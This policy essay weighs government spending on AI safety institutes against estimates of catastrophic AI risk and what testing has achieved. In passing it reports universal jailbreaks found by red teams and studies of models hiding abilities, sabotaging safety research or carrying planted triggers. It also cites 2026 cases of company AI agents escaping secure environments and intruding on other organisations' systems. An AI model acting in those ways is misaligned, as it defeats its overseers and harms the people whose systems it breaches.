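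CAISI's budget is so small that it could be justified even if CAISI never prevented a catastrophe. Preventing one death from any cause, or finding a flaw that would have let hackers do $10 million of damage, would cover a year's budget. This is good evidence that the United States is not wasting money on CAISI, but much weaker evidence on whether to multiply the budget by a hundred, since the first few engineers probably look for the most obvious dangers.

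Other uses of the money might still save more lives. In a comment on Impatient_Longtermist's post, Midtermist12 pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell, which compares charities by what they achieve per dollar, save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. At that price, $10 million would save 2,000 people. To match that, CAISI would have to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 4 in 10 million. That is about 75 times the reduction it needs to break even, but only 1/2,600 of the yearly risk on Ord's estimate.

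Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who count benefits to their own citizens and use official values for a life. That seems to be how governments set budgets. But an official who cared equally about people everywhere would need to believe CAISI is considerably more effective than the break-even figure requires.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Jones's figure of 1% of GDP is 330 times Shulman and Thornley's AI component, although all three use the same method and similar values for a life. They differ mainly in how much risk they think a dollar removes.

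Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, a whole year's GDP removes 0.25 points. Because the curve flattens as spending rises, finding the cost of the first 0.1 points takes a few steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points is one fifth of the 0.5 points that money can remove.
2. A full year's GDP leaves half of the removable risk in place, so a fraction *g* of a year's GDP leaves 0.5^*g* of it.
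3. Removing one fifth means that 0.5^*g* = 0.8, which gives *g* = 0.32.
4. At current GDP, 0.32 of a year is about $10.6 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley therefore assume that a dollar removes about 27 times as much risk as it does in Jones's model. The multiple is 24 for the first dollars on Jones's curve and 33 for the average dollar when spending equals a full year's GDP. His baseline curve approaches their preferred estimate, a cut of 0.5 points, only as spending goes to infinity.

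Part of the difference comes from the size of the risk each proposal addresses. Shulman and Thornley's package targets three dangers with a combined risk of 1.85% a decade, while Jones's targets a 1% risk from AI alone. Their $400 billion removes about 5.4% of the risk they start with. By Jones's estimates, removing the same share of his would take about $5.4 trillion, or 14 times as much. So roughly half of the 27-fold difference remains after allowing for the larger danger, and it reflects disagreement about how much risk spending can remove.

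Jones arrived at a much larger budget than Shulman and Thornley, despite making a more pessimistic assumption about money, because he looked for the best size of budget while they priced a fixed package. The mismatch of units in his model also made that size much too large.

With the units corrected, his baseline curve supports spending 1% of GDP, or $330 billion, a year only if the risk over the decade is about 2.6%. At a risk of 2.4%, the best amount to spend is zero. Such a small difference in risk changes the result so much because the curve is almost a straight line over that range of spending, so if the first dollar is worth spending, hundreds of billions more are nearly as worthwhile.

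If money removes risk 27 times as fast as Jones assumes, as Shulman and Thornley's estimate implies, his corrected model recommends spending about 1.3% of GDP a year even when the risk is only 1%. That is about $430 billion, more than his original threshold. This version assumes that AI safety work is as effective as the whole package and that it keeps working until most of the removable risk is gone. There is little evidence for either assumption.

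The figure of 33,000 therefore depends on either a risk well above 1% or safety research far more effective than Jones's baseline. Both are possible. The figure of 100 depends on weaker assumptions, because on Ord's estimate the AI spending needs to remove only about 1/700 of the danger. For the United States, the better-supported measure of the gap is between 18 and 100, depending on how much of NIST's other AI work counts as safety.

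### What belongs on the spending side

The 1% of GDP in Jones's model covers all safety spending, including spending by company laboratories, charitable grants and the cost of obeying safety rules, as well as public budgets. Comparing it with CAISI's budget alone exaggerates the gap.

AI companies probably do the most technical safety work, but they don't publish what it costs. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that all the companies' safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 350 people, and each costs $1 million a year including computing, the companies spend $350 million a year on safety. The $1 million is only an assumption, and safety experiments on the largest models could cost much more.

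Safety spending can also be estimated from total research spending. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than drug companies such as Merck and Pfizer, according to R&D World. If 5% of that went to safety, Anthropic alone would spend about $1 billion a year on it, and three companies of that size would spend about $3 billion. But the share could easily be 1% or 10%. Safety spending is also hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

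Jones's guess that companies and others spent about $1 billion in 2025 falls inside this range. Subtracting what charities gave that year leaves about $450 million for the companies. He also notes that AI laboratories impose large costs on people outside the market, so companies almost certainly choose to spend less than would be best for society. This is a reason to expect a gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

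Charitable grants are easier to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, lists about $550 million given in 2025. Of this, $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That figure counts the foundation's published grants from two funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general, so it may include some work unrelated to AI and miss unpublished grants. The advisory group Longview Philanthropy directed $60 million, more than twice its 2024 total.

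For 2026 the same digest expects about $1.8 billion, more than three times as much. Three funders make up $1.6 billion of it:

- Coefficient Giving, with $1 billion.
- Longview, with $350 million. The digest extrapolates this from a rise in the total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June.
- The OpenAI Foundation, with $250 million. This non-profit owns a large stake in OpenAI and had announced $130 million in grants. Its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

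The digest calls many of its numbers best guesses and warns that it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The 2025 total is probably right to within about a third. The 2026 total is a forecast that depends on a few donors carrying out their plans, and it could be off by half.

*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes instead that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is hard to reconcile with $550 million from charities in 2025 and a government total of about $180 million a year before Britain's October package. One explanation is that governments announce several years of funding at once, so counting announcements overstates their yearly spending. The same analysis found about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Investors expect to earn that money back, so it is a cost to society only if the companies fail to return it.

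Nobody has a comparably usable figure for the cost of complying with safety rules. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models only in August, so companies have little experience with them. Some of the cost will also overlap with company safety budgets, because developers may have run some of the required tests anyway. Rules that raised the cost of American AI investment by 1% would cost about $2.9 billion a year at the 2025 level of investment. A 0.1% increase would cost about $290 million, still more than all the governments in the narrow total spend together. These figures exclude delays to useful products, which Lashkari considered a major cost of safety policy.

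| Who pays | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments worldwide, narrow total | $180 million | $230 million, with Britain's October package | Published budgets, with placeholders for several countries |
| Charities | $550 million | $1.8 billion | Mostly published grants for 2025, mostly forecasts for 2026 |
| AI companies | $450 million | $350 million to $3 billion | Guesses about staff and research shares |
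| Compliance with safety rules | Unknown | Unknown | Illustrations only |

Excluding compliance, the world's spending on AI safety is about $1.2 billion for 2025 and between $2.4 billion and $5 billion for 2026. One percent of American GDP is 65 to 140 times the 2026 total, compared with 33,000 times what one American office receives. Jones's $100 billion is 20 to 40 times the 2026 total. His factor of 100 was reasonable for 2025 but is probably too high now because spending has grown. Impatient_Longtermist's factor of 3,000 was about ten times too high even for 2025.

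Even with $5 billion of private money, governments would have to provide nearly all of Jones's budget. But Shulman and Thornley's benchmark of $1 billion a year is less than charities alone expect to give in 2026, for much the same kinds of research.

That doesn't necessarily close the gap, because Shulman and Thornley valued a programme on top of what others were already doing. When they wrote, the public effort they singled out as promising was NSF's $20 million in grants. Charities have probably since funded some of the research that Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion would have bought, so a new government programme of that size would remove less risk than they assumed. If each death is valued at $10 million, without discounting, the programme would still break even by removing one part in 2,000 of the yearly risk that Ord estimates.

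## Are the risk estimates good enough to set a budget?

That one part in 2,000 depends on Ord's estimate. If his estimate is 200 times too high, the same $1 billion a year would have to remove a tenth of the risk, and few people would expect it to. Published estimates differ by about a factor of 200.

### Where the probabilities come from

Ord got his 10% by multiplying two judgements, a 50% chance that people will build human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe if they do. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10% by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that by then it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, strategize and outperform people in important domains. His period is about half as long as Ord's, so similar percentages imply about twice as much risk per decade. Shulman and Thornley cite both estimates and call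 the AI figures the most speculative ones they use.

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), covered 2,778 AI researchers. Most answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
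| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| Human inability to control future AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. The groups answering each question were large, so the wording probably caused most of the difference.

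Wording had a far larger effect in a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range predictions. People who answered in per cent gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Among answers given as 1 in some number, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a forecasting tournament that the same institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and paid them to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for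 AI experts.

### What newer panels and surveys find

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts several times a year. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe on that scale (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The answers depended on how fast AI improves. Assuming AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

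In 2022, the tournament's AI experts had given 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same three dates, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but four years of rapid progress do not seem to have raised experts' long-run estimates.

Other groups give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their careers make them well informed, but people who think the risk is small rarely choose those careers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and attributes the gap with AI researchers partly to who chose to attend.

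Several employees of AI companies published personal estimates of the risk in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a chance of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans", after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), which identifies him as the researcher, gives the period as the next decade. It also reports that Geoffrey Irving estimated about 50%, with no date attached, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI estimated 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow down. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). These statements show that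 people close to the technology are worried, but they leave out most of the reasoning that an official would need.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that posed the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, including discussions of these estimates, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

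The table spreads the estimates with a time limit evenly over their periods.

| Source | Estimate | Event | Average per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | Extinction | 0.05% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | More than 10% of people die | 0.3% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | Extinction | 0.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% in 100 years | Extinction or disempowerment | 0.5% |
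| Ord, 2020 | 10% in 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | More than 10% of people die | 1.3% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Over 10% by 2070 | Existential catastrophe | Over 2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% by 2100 | Extinction or disempowerment | 3.3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% in ten years | Extinction | Over 10% |

In Jones's model, optimal spending is zero if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24% to 0.33%, or below about 2.4% after the correction for units. The estimates in most rows exceed the first threshold, but only those in the last two clearly exceed the second. The panel's figures are also less alarming than this comparison suggests, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would cause a tenth as many deaths as the extinction Jones models.

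Some governments use a different rule. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which covers a separate expert panel from late 2025, notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and normally require action. The institute's panel gave 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress, so that rule would not require action. Cost-benefit analysis could still justify substantial spending, because removing a hundredth of that 1% would prevent at least 3,400 expected American deaths, worth $34 billion.

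### The case against using the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore nearly all of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but object to basing public policy on a probability that the forecaster can't justify to a sceptic. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify one.

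Forecasters can start from how often similar events have happened. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate AI risk in the same way, using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

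Theory can sometimes be used to estimate a risk when there is no record of how often the event happens. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of how companies and governments will behave as AI improves.

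Estimates of the risk have to rest on judgement, and the judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a factor of at least 100. The participants had spent months arguing with each other, and few had changed their minds. In their written explanations, most speculated about how a disaster might happen rather than using quantitative models.

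Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best forecasting record can't show officials whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

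Those numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, luck cancels out wherever they agree, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. A tournament that asked only about events with probabilities below 1% would need only about 1,000. Measuring skill at rare events is therefore hard but possible. The bigger problem is that someone who predicts dam failures or coups well may have no special insight into AI.

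Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. An unsure forecaster also has reason to report the top of their range under the scoring rule that sets no limit on the penalty for a forecast of zero that turns out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but they leave these out because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom.

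That burden is much lighter for a budget. If the US government spends $1 billion a year on safety research, it costs each American about $3 a year and doesn't forbid anyone from releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to spending, because even a 1% risk of billions of deaths would imply raising it by orders of magnitude. But their argument about legitimacy is much stronger against a ban on AI development than against a larger testing institute.

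The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the published reasoning behind several well-known risk estimates, including Carlsmith's, is too weak to support such high figures. He doubts in particular that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace, because new ideas get harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks. He also argues that a high risk in every century makes surviving this century less valuable, since a later catastrophe would probably end humanity anyway. This last argument matters if the goal is to protect a vast future population, but it has little force against Shulman and Thornley or Jones, whose main calculations count only the lives of people alive today.

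Narayanan and Kapoor later compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and rejected the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will change too slowly for AI to transform society overnight. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

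They give no probability of catastrophe in their November 2026 position, but it has consequences for budgets. Making AI systems do what people intend is only one of the many defences they want, and they call resilience the most neglected. A government that agreed would spend more on areas such as cyber defence and pandemic protection, which appear in the broad total of public spending but not in the narrow one.

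### How low can the risk be?

Shulman and Thornley say their estimates need not be perfectly accurate, because it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". The superforecasters' 0.38% is a good test of this claim, because it is the lowest of the main estimates and comes from the group that Narayanan and Kapoor would trust more, if they trusted either.

Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the risk comes to about 0.05% a decade. That is a fifth of Jones's lowest threshold and about a fiftieth of the corrected one, so optimal spending in his model is zero. But it still means about 16,600 expected American deaths a year. The table shows how much of the yearly risk a programme must remove to break even, at $10 million a life and without discounting. The Ord column assumes that a catastrophe kills five ninths of the population.

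| Yearly spending | Superforecasters | AI experts in the tournament | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, $10 million | 1 part in 16,600 | 1 part in 131,000 | 1 part in 200,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI component, $1 billion | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Jones's usual proposal, $100 billion | 60% | 8% | 5% |
| 1% of US GDP, $330 billion | More than all of it | 25% | 17% |

Shulman and Thornley's reply works well for small programmes. CAISI's budget passes a cost-benefit test on any of these estimates if the institute does any good at all, and $1 billion a year could plausibly pass on the lowest. The reply fails for the largest proposals. Even if a programme costing 1% of GDP removed all the risk that superforecasters estimate, the benefit would be worth only about half the cost. How much of the risk the money would remove also matters, and it matters more when the risk estimate is lower.

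Jones's model does not justify spending even the $10 million at this level of risk, because on his baseline curve each dollar yields only about two cents' worth of safety. CAISI would have to be about 50 times as effective as the baseline to cover its cost, which is possible for a small team.

Spreading the 0.38% evenly, however, overstates the near-term benefits of spending. The superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction at one in a million by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. On those forecasts, removing the whole risk up to 2030 would be worth about $420 million a year to Americans, so a programme costing $1 billion a year could pay for itself only by also lowering the risk in later decades. Spending $10 billion over ten years would break even if it removed about 1% of the risk forecast for 2031 to 2050, or about 3% if the benefits are discounted at 7% for fifteen years.

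The extinction figure also leaves out disasters that most people survive. If each of the superforecasters' other catastrophes killed only a tenth of humanity, a person's risk of dying from AI by 2100 would rise from 0.38% to about 0.56%. So the table's first column probably understates the value of safety spending by a third or more.

The other main reply is that a government can't avoid taking a position on the risk, even if its officials refuse to discuss probabilities, because its spending choices make sense only at some levels of risk. Suppose officials think a $1 billion programme would remove 1% of the danger, and they reject it because its benefits don't cover its cost. They are then acting as if the risk of an American being killed by AI is below about 0.03% a decade, which is lower than the superforecasters' figure. If they think the programme would remove only 0.1% of the danger,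 the implied risk is below about 0.3%.

This reply assumes that officials accept cost-benefit analysis. They could reject the programme because a hospital would save more lives for the same money, or because they think the public would not accept spending based on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest choosing without any estimate, by adopting policies that work across a range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay pointed out that such policies should also help if the risk is high, and that people who think nobody can estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

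*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities in policy. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, argued that numbers make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, which vague warnings do not.

### The average and the typical estimate

Expected deaths depend on the average of the possible risk levels, and wide uncertainty can make that average large. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should budget for a risk of about 5%, not the logarithmic midpoint of about 0.3%. So doubt about an estimate is not by itself a reason to treat the risk as small.

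*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's essay for an AI forecasting competition, argues against relying on the average because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. It estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and calculates that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The risk may well be low, but the chance that it is high still accounts for most of the expected deaths.

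Averaging has a serious weakness, though, because it gives the most extreme views the most influence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). An official who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% and gives Yampolskiy's view a weight of just 1% gets about 1.4%, more than three times as much. Nobody has a good method for choosing that weight. The same survey found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so some low estimates may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments.

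The surveys and the model also measure different things. Researchers who say 5% are predicting what will happen given the safety work they expect companies and governments to do. Jones's initial risk leaves that work out, so it should be higher than the survey figure, though nobody knows by how much. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone could define such a baseline for AI, because companies already make their systems controllable to sell them.

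### What happened in 2026

AI has improved faster than most people in the 2022 tournament expected. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the advances that later happened an average probability of only 9.7%, and subject experts 24.6%. The comparison favours anyone who expected a lot of progress, because it leaves out predicted advances that never happened. It is still a reason to be careful about preferring superforecasters to experts on AI.

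Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks as 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date. In the institute's later survey, experts thought that a catastrophe would be about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 2022 estimate by five would raise it to about 0.25% a decade, which is probably too high because the original estimate already allowed for some chance of rapid progress. Even a 0.25% risk would be a tenth of Jones's corrected threshold, although a $1 billion programme would have to remove only about 0.12% of that risk to justify its cost.

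Faster progress also weakens one of Thorstad's objections. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported large gains within a year in how independently AI systems work, how well they hack and how much they speed up AI research. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. According to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. Shulman and Thornley had allowed that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away. That now looks less likely, which makes it harder to defend spreading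 the risk evenly over a century.

AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems during 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). These incidents are strong evidence that capable systems sometimes act outside the limits their developers intended. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, which would also require a system that people can't stop. The International AI Safety Report had concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, according to Scribner (2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

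Forecasters can count incidents, though, and smaller disasters are easier to predict than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

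A government could use these forecasts to set a budget without estimating the chance of extinction, but the threshold covers events of very different sizes. At $10 million per death, an event that kills fifty people is a $500 million loss, and a 62% chance of one by 2050 is an expected loss of about $13 million a year. CAISI's $10 million would have to prevent about four fifths of that worldwide harm to break even. If the event instead caused $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be about $2.5 billion a year, and CAISI would break even by preventing one part in 250 of it. A programme costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent 40%, so harms of this size would probably not justify it on their own.

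## Would more government money reduce the risk?

None of the break-even figures so far establish whether more spending would reduce the risk. CAISI needs to remove only a tiny part of the AI risk to pay for itself, but it removes none if nobody acts on its findings. Public money could lower the risk by paying for tests of models before release, research on controlling AI systems, technical standards, advice to the officials who write the rules, and preparation for incidents. The evidence is strongest for testing, though most of that evidence comes from the institutes and the companies they work with.

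### What testing has changed

AISI has a red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. Much of its work concerns safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse requests such as help with building a biological weapon. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave the British testers unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without any guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. He also wrote that this work led developers to make concrete changes.

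Company documents partly confirm this. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These documents are better evidence than an institute's own review of its year, although companies also gain from showing that outsiders have tested their models.

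It is much harder to say how much these fixes lower the risk of a catastrophe. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A developer can block the method the testers used, but a determined attacker will look for another. The company's staff might have found the same weakness a week later, in which case the public money bought one week of protection. Beaumont's list of ten achievements doesn't include any release that a developer delayed or cancelled because of a test.

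Testing a model just before its public release also comes too late to prevent some of the danger. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026).

The US government's strongest intervention in an AI release came in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Mythos and Fable offline. Transformer reported that CAISI, which tests AI for the government, seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but that people close to the president drove the decision and CAISI's findings had little influence. A larger testing budget would probably not have given those findings more influence.

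### Research, standards, advice and preparation

AISI studies whether models hide their abilities during tests and whether they would sabotage safety research. With Anthropic, it showed that corrupting a tiny part of a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger in the model. It also offers ControlArena, free software for testing ways to keep an untrustworthy model under control. This work helps developers find problems, but nobody has shown that it has made a loss of control less likely.

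AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have significant limitations. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as seeing "no reliable evidence" that these techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". That supports spending more on research, because the problem is unsolved, but it also makes it hard to argue that the money spent so far has bought much protection against the most serious risk.

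Standards could be the cheapest way to reduce risk, because many developers can reuse the work of one small team. AISI's Inspect software, for example, has users in governments, companies and universities around the world. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is also popular with organisations. But a company can adopt a voluntary standard, or say that it has, without changing any decision about a model.

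The directors' letter is the clearest example of an institute influencing a government. Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The same day, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain leads the group in 2027. Whether this lowers the risk depends on what governments then agree.

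AISI has also run crisis exercises with national security officials. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The announcement also reports that two pilots used AI to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. This is one of the few measurable results, but it protects computers from attack and doesn't make AI itself safer.

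### The case that money is the limit

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to ask for more money for NIST's AI work, including CAISI's, but named no figure. They mostly argued that testing and standards would keep America ahead, and didn't mention catastrophe.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government needs money to attract testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. Representative Obernolte, who in June had withdrawn his amendment for $100 million a year, said at the hearing that CAISI would eventually need close to that sum. Transformer's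 sources gave another reason his bill stayed at $20 million. A House rule, they said, barred amendments from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that also signed the April letter, made the most detailed estimate. It listed the tasks the administration had given CAISI, estimated how many people each would need, and priced a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. A minimal centre that could run basic tests and write baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. A centre that could do all the tasks would cost up to $84 million, enough for about 185 staff on these assumptions. The think tank puts CAISI's current funding at $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

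It also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its institute the same share of government spending as Britain does. That looks too high, because AISI's £66 million was about 0.005% of Britain's roughly £1.4 trillion in public spending, and the same share of about $7 trillion in US federal spending would be roughly $330 million.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that a larger body, called CAISI+, would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Much of the difference from the Institute for Progress's plan is a computing facility secure enough to keep out hostile governments, which testers would need to hold copies of the most dangerous models.

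The table shows what each proposal would have to achieve to break even, valuing each life at $10 million and using the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk. It spreads the cost of setting up CAISI+ over ten years.

| Proposal | Yearly cost | Expected American deaths to prevent each year | Share of the yearly AI risk to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | 2 | 1 part in 8,300 |
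| Institute for Progress, minimal centre | $26 million | 2.6 | 1 part in 6,400 |
| Institute for Progress, full centre | $84 million | 8.4 | 1 part in 2,000 |
| Obernolte's own estimate of need | $100 million | 10 | 1 part in 1,700 |
| CAISI+, lowest estimate | $83 million | 8.3 | 1 part in 2,000 |
| CAISI+, highest estimate | $183 million | 18 | 1 part in 900 |

People who have listed the work therefore ask for at most a fifth of Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year, and a tiny fraction of what Jones proposes. These plans mainly cover a testing and standards body, whereas Shulman and Thornley's figure also includes research elsewhere. A government can spend more on research grants without hiring many people. Beaumont reported that AISI's funding programmes attracted thousands of proposals, which suggests there is more research to fund, though the count doesn't show how many proposals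 are good.

### How fast an institute can grow

Specialists are scarce, and a bigger budget doesn't automatically attract them. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington topped out at about $195,000 in 2025. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that, which NIST can do under special hiring rules. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer described in mid-2026 as CAISI's head of AI safety, joined OpenAI's board in September.

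Britain's experience is more encouraging, because AISI built a technical staff of over 100 in less than three years. DSIT (2026) raised its rating of the chance of a skills shortage from "possible" to "likely", but that rating covers digital skills across the whole department, which said it was still recruiting successfully. Some of the benefit is lost, though, when an institute hires from AI companies. If a safety researcher leaves Anthropic for AISI, the world has an extra independent tester but one fewer person making Anthropic's models safer.

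Transformer reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has about 30 technical staff. Reaching 185 would mean doubling in size every year for more than two and a half years. The plan for CAISI+ allows at least 18 months to reach its full size of 80 to 150 technical staff, which looks optimistic for an agency that committed only three quarters of its AI money in 2025. When a team doubles every year, half its staff have been there for less than a year, and the other half have to train them as well as test models.

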